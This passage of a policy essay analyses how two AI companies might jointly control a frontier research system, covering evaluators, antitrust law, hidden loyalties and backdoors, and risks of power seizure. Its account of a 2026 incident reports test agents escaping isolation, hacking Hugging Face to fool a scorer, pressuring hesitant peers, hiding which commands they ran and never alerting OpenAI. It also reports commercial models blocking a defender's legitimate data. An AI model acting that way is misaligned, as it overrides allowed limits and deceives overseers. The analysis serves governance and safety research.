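A and B could build on these arrangements but would have to change several terms. Transluce's restriction on internal-only models would not work here, because a secret successor would be internal-only. If A decided what the evaluators could see, it could withhold evidence of a breach. An outside arbitrator should quickly decide disputes over access.

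Confidentiality may be easier to solve. When METR assessed Anthropic's research speed, it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk despite the company's redactions. B could accept a similar report from an evaluator inside A, and would learn whether A had kept the agreement without learning how A trains its models. B might trust the report more if B had chosen the evaluator, as Argentina and Brazil choose the inspectors for each other's nuclear plants. The evaluator would then have to wait some time before taking a job at either company.

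An evaluator that knows both companies' secrets is also a target for attackers. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions. A and B could address this by agreeing in their contract that if an evaluator finds a serious breach, the system stops automatically until an arbitrator has heard both sides.

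### A system that favours one side

A could obey every rule about copies and chips and still cheat if the system secretly worked for A. A system with such a hidden loyalty might give B's researchers slightly worse advice, or design a successor that obeyed A. B has reason to worry about this because A trained the first system alone. Someone other than A could also have planted the loyalty, or it could have developed unintentionally in training.

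Researchers can plant hidden behaviour in a model to see whether others can find it. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code normally and flawed code when they saw a certain cue, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. The next year Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. Three teams found it, but the fourth, the only one without access to the weights and training data, did not. B would probably do no better with only an account on A's system, so it should insist that evaluators get the training data and can study the weights inside the guarded building.

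B can also compare how the system treats the two companies. Suppose it solves half of A's research problems but, because of a hidden loyalty to A, only 48% of equally difficult ones from B. The companies would need to run nearly 10,000 problems for each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A research system with thousands of agents could do that many, but models sometimes recognise tests and behave differently in them. The server program should therefore hide which company is asking, during real work as well as tests, to make it harder for the system to favour A. The content of a request may still reveal that it came from B.

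None of these methods can prove that a model has no hidden loyalty. Training the next system jointly would help more, with both companies approving the data and keeping a signed record of each step. But the current system would probably do much of the work of building the next one, so A and B should have that work checked by people and by models that predate the agreement.

### How fast a breach must come to light

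In nuclear diplomacy, breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough material for one bomb if it broke the rules. For A and B, it is how long one company would need to gain sole use of the shared system or a better one. With a usable copy of the weights and enough chips, that could be less than a day. A company that had to train a successor first would probably need months, which could be long enough for checks to come in time.

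Suppose A secretly keeps improving its own model at the current pace, so that its time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If B finds out after 14 days, A's horizon will have grown by about 9%, and if B finds out after three months, by about 78%. B would usually have made some progress too. If the agreement allowed both companies' time horizons to grow fourfold a year, A would be 4% ahead of B after 14 days and 26% ahead after three months.

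Detection time depends on how often the companies run each check and how likely it is to find a breach. A weekly check with an even chance of finding the breach would take two weeks on average. If the chance were one in thirteen, it would take three months. Weekly checks would also produce false alarms. Running five on each company would mean 520 checks a year, and if 1% of them wrongly indicated a breach, A and B would face about five false accusations a year. They would need a quick second check before anyone stopped the system.

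The current evaluations would be too slow if the evaluators reported only at the end. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, long enough for time horizons to more than double. An evaluator who finds a secret training run must be able to tell both companies that day. B could then refuse to renew the shared system's weekly permission, but this wouldn't stop a model that A was training elsewhere. To stop that, B would need a court order, or an agreement with A's cloud providers and data-centre host that they will cut off the chips when the arbitrator confirms the breach.

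## Would the law allow it?

A court would enforce the agreement between A and B only if it were legal, and American law often forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less. A and B could probably share the system and set rules for its use. A promise to slow their own research carries much more legal risk. If a court found that promise illegal, A could probably break it without owing B anything.

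### Agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. They first ask whether there was an agreement. A company that slows down alone hasn't made one, but A and B would have a signed contract.

Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the companies' reasons. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists fixing prices, dividing up markets and limiting output as the main examples.

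Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or slowing innovation. The companies then have to show that it helps competition, perhaps by creating a product that neither could have made alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Otherwise the court weighs the harm against the benefit. Defendants win most of these cases, so A and B's lawyers would try hard to get the agreement judged this way.

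The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and customers can sue, and customers who win collect three times their losses. Suppose ten million subscribers pay $20 a month for a year, and a court finds that an illegal slowdown made the service worth 5% less. The subscribers would have lost $120 million, and the companies would owe them $360 million.

### Sharing, limiting and slowing

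Sharing the system is the easiest part to defend, because the best research system would be available to two companies rather than one. Courts also let a genuine joint venture make ordinary business decisions. In *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a joint venture of Texaco and Shell could charge a single price for the petrol it sold under both brands. A and B's joint company could likewise set a price for access to the shared system, but A and B couldn't agree on the prices of their own chatbots.

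The companies would also have to be careful about what they learned from each other. Felstead warns that exchanging sensitive information, such as planned release dates, can soften competition between rivals even without a formal agreement. This is another reason to have the server program hide each company's requests from the other and to have outside evaluators do the inspecting.

A third developer, C, might sue if A and B kept it out. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a cooperative of newspapers whose rules let members block their local competitors from joining. C would have a similar complaint if either company could veto its admission, especially if nobody could compete without the system.

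Limits on how A and B use the system are usually legal if the venture reasonably needs them. A ban on copying the weights, a cap on outgoing data and a fixed share of computing hours should all qualify. A veto over new customers is riskier. If A blocked B's sales to businesses while B blocked A's sales to consumers, they would in effect have divided the market, which is illegal per se.

An agreement on how fast to develop AI is the hardest kind to defend, because competitors who agree not to develop or release products are limiting output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, writes that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, but also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

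The legal risk of a pause depends on how the companies arrange it. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers should also stop work on similar models. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself, and none if a law requires the pause. A contract between the companies to pause could be illegal per se. Separate contracts with the same auditor, who tells every company to pause when one model fails, are somewhat safer, but one company's failure still holds back the others' products. A and B would be close to this arrangement if they used the same embedded evaluator.

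OpenAI's old promise to step aside for a rival raises a similar problem. Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own but would need the rival's consent to start assisting it, and the two might then have an illegal agreement to limit output.

A and B's veto over successors may be legally safer than a general speed limit. If the joint company can't train a successor without both signatures, the rule concerns its own product, and a court might see this as an ordinary decision by its owners. Some risk remains, because the Supreme Court held in *American Needle v. NFL* (2010) that owners who remain competitors can conspire through a joint venture. A rule about what A and B may train in their own data centres looks much more like a limit on output. Leaving that rule out makes the arrangement easier to defend in court, but it also lets A get around the veto by building a better system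 elsewhere.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In the invented bargain between A and B, sharing was worth 12 more than racing only because it made a catastrophe less likely. A court that followed the engineers' case might count none of that 12. It would count faster research as a benefit, even though the agreement is partly meant to prevent it.

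Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the companies. He still expects a company's lawyers to worry about years of litigation. To work, a pause needs commitments, notification, verification and penalties, each of which also helps prove that the competitors had an agreement.

### Merger review

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, would probably apply if A transferred its weights to a company that A and B both owned. In *Penn-Olin* (1964), the Supreme Court held that the section covers joint ventures, and told lower courts to ask whether one parent would have entered the market alone while the other remained a potential competitor. B, which is only a few months behind, would almost certainly have built its own system.

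The Justice Department and the FTC measure concentration by adding the squares of all the companies' market shares. Under their 2023 guidelines, they presume a merger is harmful if it brings the total above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. If A and B each had 30% of the market, a full merger would raise the total by 2 × 30 × 30 = 1,800. A joint company covers only part of its parents' business, so A and B could argue that this figure exaggerates the harm.

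Companies also have to notify the agencies of large deals and wait 30 days before completing them, and the agencies can extend the wait by demanding more documents. A thorough investigation often takes about a year, and A and B couldn't start running the joint company in the meantime. They could probably avoid the wait if A kept the system and gave B a non-exclusive licence, but A would then still own everything.

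The Clayton Act also generally bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing companies. If the joint company sold access to customers, A's and B's executives might not be able to sit on its board. The companies would then need more independent directors, whom they might want anyway to break deadlocks.

### The waiver request and the subscribers' lawsuit

When the leading companies' safety talks became public in September 2026, their leaders disagreed about whether the law already allowed enough coordination. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination most helpful for pacing is legally difficult and needs government support. He wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin.

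Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, cited two precedents: airlines may share sensitive information for safety, and the Obama administration made clear that companies could do so to defend against cyberattacks. These precedents would help A and B tell each other about dangerous incidents, but they don't show that two companies may agree on when to train a model. Altman could therefore be right about safety work in general while Amodei is right about pacing.

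Officials were sceptical. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption together with rules that would keep newcomers out. Attorney General Todd Blanche wanted to consult the rest of the administration before taking a position. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would go well beyond a waiver for conversations and let them slow development together.

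Smaller competitors and antitrust campaigners were harsher. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the large companies' plan "a cartel by another name". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, since a leading company would ask for much the same thing whether it wanted to protect its position or feared its own technology. A and B could partly address this suspicion by publishing their agreement and letting C join on fair terms.

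On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the four want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes a subscription worth less.

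According to the complaint, the companies coordinated largely on 12 September, the day Amodei made his proposals and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported them. The complaint also cites the July statement by employees of the leading developers. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself, lobbying for regulation or asking for an exemption.

Press coverage up to early December shows no ruling in the case. The subscribers' main difficulty will probably be proving there was an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs can't rely only on competitors having acted alike, and public replies to an essay are much vaguer than a contract. Subscribers who sued A and B wouldn't have this difficulty.

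In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' views on whether competing AI companies need special protection if they agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought the engineers' case might prevent the agencies from weighing safety against lost competition. This expert preferred guidance to a statute because the agencies can change or withdraw it more easily. A third preferred that the government regulate AI directly, arguing that the developers had shown they lacked the right incentives.

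### Existing routes

The government couldn't have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit just by promising not to sue the companies itself. A and B have several other options, but not all of them protect the companies against the same parties.

| Route | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and production, from automatic illegality and triple damages | Limits on sales and on most outside research |
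| Justice Department business review letter | Conduct that the department says it doesn't intend to challenge | Suits by states and customers, or by the department if it changes its mind |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Actions that carry out an agreement approved by the government | Anything outside the approved agreement |
| New statute with an exemption | Whatever Congress includes | Whatever Congress leaves out |
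| New statute that requires a slower pace | Obeying the required limits | Private promises to go further |

Congress passed the first version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984 because it feared that antitrust law was discouraging joint research. Companies that form a research venture by contract can file a notification within 90 days. Courts then have to judge the venture under the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can collect only their actual losses from conduct the notification covers. In the example of the ten million subscribers, this would reduce the damages from $360 million to $120 million, if the act covered the conduct.

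The act excludes much of what would make A and B's agreement useful. It doesn't protect rules about selling the parties' products. It also doesn't protect limits on a member's other research, unless the venture reasonably needs them to prevent misuse of its results or of secrets that members contributed. A and B could argue that this exception covers a ban on using the shared system to design a private successor. A ban on training any powerful successor would be much harder to justify under it. Felstead suggests amending the act to allow safety pauses that are transparent, time-limited and open to review.

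To get a business review letter, A and B would describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department can say that it doesn't intend to, say that it will, or decline to answer. Felstead thinks the possibility of getting no answer may explain why frontier developers hadn't asked by late 2025. Even a favourable letter states only the department's present intention, which could change under a new administration.

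General guidance could also help, but there is less of it since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in 2000. Those guidelines treated a research venture as safe if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI might count as three such efforts, but not if A's system were far better than theirs.

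The agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines on 23 February 2026, and the revision was still under way in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Mercatus Center, a research institute that favours free markets, told the agencies that the central question is whether a collaboration would reduce consumer welfare, for example by suppressing innovation. An agreement between A and B meant to slow innovation would have trouble passing that test.

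Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the president work with companies on voluntary agreements that support national defence. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. A company that keeps to the approved agreement and follows the rules then has a defence against antitrust claims, including those brought by customers. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. An agreement between A and B might qualify if the president considered an uncontrolled AI race a threat to national defence, but he could equally decide that national defence required them to develop AI faster.

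Congress could write a new antitrust exemption. In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill with antitrust exceptions for AI companies that cooperate on security risks. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argue that legislation would stop antitrust law from discouraging legitimate cooperation.

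An earlier draft by the Law Reform Institute would exempt companies that exchange "information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or mitigate risks from frontier models. B could use this exemption to warn A about a dangerous successor. It is much less clear that refusing to sign for a training run counts as assistance, and sharing profits from the system certainly doesn't.

A law that required every developer to slow down would be simpler, because companies that obey the law aren't conspiring. Amodei's proposed speed limits would work this way if Congress passed them. A and B could then share their system under fairly ordinary joint-venture rules and let the government set the pace. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for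 joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

### European law

A and B both sell in Europe, so they would also have to comply with European competition law. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement has to improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only the restrictions needed to achieve these benefits, and leave substantial competition in the market. Companies judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies. If they are wrong, the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

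These conditions leave more room for arguments about safety than the American engineers' case does. In 1999 the Commission approved an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop making and importing their least efficient models, partly because lower pollution would benefit society. A and B could similarly argue that European consumers would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe. They would have more trouble showing that their agreement left enough competition if nobody else had a comparable system.

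The EU also automatically exempts some joint research when the competitors' combined market share is no more than 25%. Partners may then restrict each other's independent research in the same field while the joint project lasts. The American research act mostly doesn't protect such restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic probably have too large a combined share to qualify for the EU exemption.

### Directors and shareholders

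OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and the public benefit named in its charter. In the invented bargain, an equal split gave A 46, when it could expect 56 from racing. A's directors could justify that sacrifice more easily if A were a public benefit corporation than if it were an ordinary company. Delaware courts accept such a decision by a public benefit corporation's directors if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it.

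Shareholders can sue if they think the directors failed to balance these interests. They must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For a private company worth a trillion dollars, 2% would be $20 billion. Anthropic has been listed since November 2026, so many more investors can now bring such a suit. The people meant to receive the public benefit can't sue on that basis.

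As a listed company, Anthropic would normally have to disclose a major contract outside its ordinary business within four business days, but it could omit some sensitive terms. If it transferred its best system to a joint company, shareholders might claim that it was disposing of substantially all its assets, which would require their vote. Anthropic could answer that it still had its staff, customers and older models.

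Both companies have arrangements that protect directors from some of this pressure. In 2023 Anthropic set up a trust to choose a growing share of its board, eventually a majority. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only the company's mission on safety and security questions. OpenAI's board could cite this agreement to defend sharing, but shareholders might argue that giving a rival half the votes was a business decision.

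### Investors and cloud partners

A might not be free to promise B joint control, because others may already have rights to A's models. Under a deal announced in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. If OpenAI were A, Microsoft might be able to use the shared system without B's consent. OpenAI would have to buy back those rights or bring Microsoft into the agreement.

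Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and sell access to Claude through their clouds, so its weights are on their machines. If their contracts entitled them to every new model, Anthropic would need their consent to keep the shared system's successors in one guarded building. Google might also object to a deal that strengthened OpenAI. An approved voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act can provide a defence against breach-of-contract claims, but only for actions taken during an emergency.

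### A foreign developer

If B were Chinese, American rules would probably prevent the agreement. A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 bars Americans from entering joint ventures with Chinese companies to develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The companies would also need chips that the United States restricts. A British or French developer would face fewer obstacles, but the US government could still review its stake in an American joint company and block it on national security grounds.

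The United States has come close to controlling the export of weights as well. A rule from January 2025 would have required a licence to send many countries the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Under a similar rule, showing the weights to a foreign engineer inside the United States could also count as an export.

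Splitting the key might help with such a rule. Under American regulations, sending controlled technology abroad generally isn't an export if strong encryption protects it the whole way, with exceptions for certain countries. But giving someone the means to decrypt it can require the same licence as giving them the technology itself. One share of a two-of-two key reveals nothing, so B could argue that holding a share isn't an export. A court or regulator might disagree if B's share, combined with A's, let B's researchers use the system every day.

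## Would shared control reduce the dangers?

Joint control is meant to guard against three dangers: one company or faction could use the system to seize power, developers could rush and skip precautions, and the system might not do what its makers intend. The arrangement between A and B would help most against a seizure of power, but it could make a badly behaved system more dangerous.

### A seizure of power

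Suppose a faction, such as a chief executive and a few loyal engineers, has a 5% chance of gaining complete control of company A, and another faction independently has the same chance at company B. If each company has its own system, the chance that a faction gains control of at least one system is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. If the companies share a system that nobody can copy or modify without both signatures, one group would have to capture both companies to control it, and the chance falls to about 0.25%.

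That calculation covers only the actions that need two signatures. Each company can use the system alone during its agreed hours, so a faction at company B could plan cyberattacks or a propaganda campaign with a stronger system than it had before the agreement. Company A might not notice, because the server program hides each company's requests from the other, partly to satisfy antitrust law. To prevent this, an outside reviewer would have to read the requests, or the system would have to refuse the harmful ones.

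The leaders of A and B could also use the system together against everyone else. The hostility between OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders makes a bargain harder to reach, but it would also make this collusion less likely. Requiring a third signature from outside both companies would be safer, since it would still protect against collusion if the leaders reconciled.

*Human empowerment in an AI society* distinguishes a few people taking power from everyone losing it at once, as countries do in an arms race that none of them wanted. Requiring both companies to sign off on decisions can stop one from dominating the other, but it doesn't stop both from gradually leaving those decisions to the system.

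### Haste

Sharing the system makes the companies more careful only if they also agree on when to train its successors. Otherwise, sharing closes the gap between them, and the race model predicts that companies take fewer precautions when a race is close.

Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer couldn't use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself, which the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls hopelessly inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI that Anthropic could no longer stop, in which case the six waits would total 84 days.

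On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, so these waits would just about reach his range. The real delay would be shorter, because research wouldn't stop completely during each wait. A and B could write the waits into their agreement without waiting for Congress, if antitrust law allowed it.

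Others think a year or two is far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. That lead may be short, since Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with published weights, reached frontier-level performance in July. With other developers this close, A and B could probably gain months of extra safety research but not years, unless the others slowed down too.

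### One system or two

If A and B share a system, they may rely on one model instead of two. Suppose each of two independently built systems has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, such as a hidden goal its makers never intended. If one flawed system is enough for disaster, two systems give a risk of 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and one shared system gives 10%. But if a sound system can contain a flawed one, disaster requires both to be flawed. Two systems then give a risk of 0.1² = 1%, while the shared one still gives 10%.

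| | One flawed system is enough | A sound system contains a flawed one |
|---|---|---|
| One shared system | 10% | 10% |
| Two systems, independent flaws | 19% | 1% |
| Two systems, and if one is flawed the other has a 50% chance of a flaw | 15% | 5% |

The true risk is probably between the two columns. If flaws are independent, the chance that exactly one system is flawed is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. If the sound system contains the flawed one with probability *q*, the total risk is 0.01 + 0.18 × (1 − *q*). This equals the shared system's 10% when *q* is one half.

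If the companies share one of two similar systems, their choice is effectively random, so when exactly one system is flawed, they pick it half the time. Keeping both is therefore safer only if the sound system would win more than half the time. This break-even point stays at one half however likely flaws are, and even if the flaws aren't independent.

Sharing could also change the chance of a flaw. If both companies' safety teams worked on one system and halved its risk of a flaw from 10% to 5%, keeping two systems would be safer only if a sound system could contain a flawed one more than 78% of the time. In a race, B's system would be a few months behind A's and might be too weak to contain it.

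A third developer, C, would still have its own system, so sharing between A and B would reduce the number of systems from three to two. If one flaw is enough, sharing would reduce the risk from 27% to 19%. If any sound system could contain the others, sharing would raise the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The best real evidence on whether one flawed system is enough comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a hacking test that required each to retrieve hidden data from a target program. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet.

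Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly looking for a way to fool the program that scored the test.

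Many agents had tasks that couldn't be done. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but kept going because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had found it.

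Running many copies of one model provided little protection. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. One agent talked another out of emailing a real person. But OpenAI writes that when a different agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. If the shared system had a similar flaw, all of A's and B's agents would have it.

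A different model might also have the same flaw. An internal research model carried out most of the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Companies use similar methods and reward their models for similar things, so the table's last row is probably more realistic than the row with independent flaws.

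Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that other AI systems helped the company detect the intrusion and go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack data because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, on its own computers. If A and B's shared system had been the only capable model and had blocked the data in the same way, Hugging Face would have had no other capable model to use.

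This was still a clean-up after a successful attack. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish, so most of the attackers may already have stopped when Hugging Face responded. Also, the agents' only goal was to pass a test. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet, but he also expects well-built AI to be one of the best defences against carelessly built AI. The incident doesn't settle whether a sound system would contain a flawed one more than half the time. But it suggests that A and B should keep some separately built models to monitor the shared one, even though that would make it easier for either company to leave.

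Joint control might have helped earlier. One OpenAI team noticed some of the message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant it was. They closed some security holes and let testing resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. If restarting the tests had required a rival's approval, the rival would have had good reason to ask what had gone wrong. But it would have needed its own access to the logs, because the people at OpenAI answering its questions didn't fully know.

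OpenAI afterwards locked away the internal model's weights and delayed its largest training runs, without any rival requiring it to. It also tightened its isolation of agents, but better security may not be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their test environments.

### Who else should have a say?

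Sharing control between two companies would still leave it with a very small group. Dave Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that AI companies shouldn't be allowed to regulate themselves, even if their leaders mean well, because they will drop any rule that gets in their way. He points out that supervisors work inside banks only because governments require it. He predicts that an evaluator who works at Anthropic's offices for a fifth of an Anthropic salary will eventually apply for a job there, and he compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's failure as Enron's auditor.

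A rival developer that shares control differs from a friendly auditor because it would have its own money and experts, and would lose a great deal if its partner cheated. It would therefore be good at protecting its own interests, but would have no reason to object when both companies gain at the public's expense, such as by keeping a third developer out or charging too much.

Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to the concentration itself. He describes an Anthropic policy that could have secretly worsened answers for users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic withdrew it after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the deeper problem was that the company assumed the decision was its to make. "Good intentions are not a governance system," he writes. He wants a public research commons with enough computing power for independent scientists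 to work on leading models. A and B could set aside some of the shared system's hours for such scientists, who would then depend on the companies for access.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta would spread access much further. According to Axios, he sees widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future run by a few companies and governments, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that open models give defenders more tools. Hugging Face's experience with GLM-5.2 supports Huang's argument. But attackers can use the same tools, and nobody can recall published weights.

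This disagreement, like the choice between one system and two, depends largely on whether sound systems could contain a flawed one. With ten groups, each having a system with an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw, the risk of disaster would be 65% if one flawed system were enough to cause it, and one in ten billion if any sound system could contain the others. Supporters of open weights are relying on containment, so they should want strong evidence that defenders would usually win before anybody publishes a system as capable as A's.

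Elected governments have a better claim than either company to decide how dangerous AI may become. Lovely (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that no one voted for the project of replacing people with machines, and that people wouldn't vote for it if they could. Altman says he wants the government to hold the tools for pacing AI and to decide when to use them. If legislators are to make that decision, two companies shouldn't make it first by contract.

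A government with sole control could also seize power. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from government contracts in February 2026 because the company wouldn't let it use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. If the government had held the model's weights, it wouldn't have needed the company's permission. It would be safer for legislators to set the limits, and for a public body to hold one of several keys and be able to stop the system on its own. Foreign voters would still have no say in a system that also affects them.

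### Stopping instead

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would give the companies no vote, and want a globally coordinated halt. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a plan that fails if Sam Altman refuses "is no plan at all". They think the heads of the leading companies aren't honest enough to make deals with, and that even a sincere chief executive couldn't do much, because investors might replace him and other developers would carry on if his company closed.

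Häggström also wants the companies to stop, whatever their competitors do, a position he calls "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible while negotiating with China, and would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

If these systems are as dangerous as feared, sharing one hardly helps. If the chance that a system has a serious flaw is 90% rather than 10%, one shared system carries a 90% risk. Two systems carry a 99% risk if one flawed system is enough to cause serious harm, and 81% if a sound system can contain a flawed one. None of these risks is acceptable. The agreement would also give developer B the strongest system immediately, which could speed up its research.

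Amodei opposes a halt, partly because he fears authoritarian states, but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The more modest reply is that joint control needn't compete with a halt. A government that wanted a halt would need logs, chip accounting and a way to stop the machines, and A and B would already have these. But the agreement would do harm if politicians took it as proof that the industry had solved the problem.

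### Can people control what they don't understand?

All these safeguards ultimately depend on a person deciding whether to sign off. Suppose the shared system designs a successor and supports its claim that the successor is safe with 2,000 pages of mathematics that nobody at either company can follow. The directors of A and B can each veto the successor, but both would be relying on advice from the system that designed it.

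In the earlier example, each company recognised a dangerous system 80% of the time, so the two together caught 96%, assuming their judgments were independent. If the shared system's report hides half of all dangers from both companies, together they catch only 48%, while one company alone would catch 40%. B's veto then adds 8 percentage points instead of 16.

People already struggle to check the work of much weaker systems. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of the agents' behaviour and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The hacking agents had also learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and they succeeded in parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined.

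A and B could improve their chances by having separately built models look for mistakes in the report, demanding experiments that people can check, and approving smaller changes that are easy to reverse. These measures work only while the checking models are strong enough to find the mistakes, which is another reason not to let the shared system become far more capable than other models.

Refusing is easier than approving, because a director who doesn't understand a successor can decline to sign. A rule of refusing when in doubt would protect people for longer than relying on directors to judge every design correctly. But each refusal has a downside. The system might report, perhaps truthfully, that the successor would cure a major cancer or that C will overtake them in three months. After enough good advice, the directors may start signing whatever the system recommends, so that it makes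 the decisions in practice even though they still hold both keys.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has a similar fear on a larger scale, that within 5 to 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

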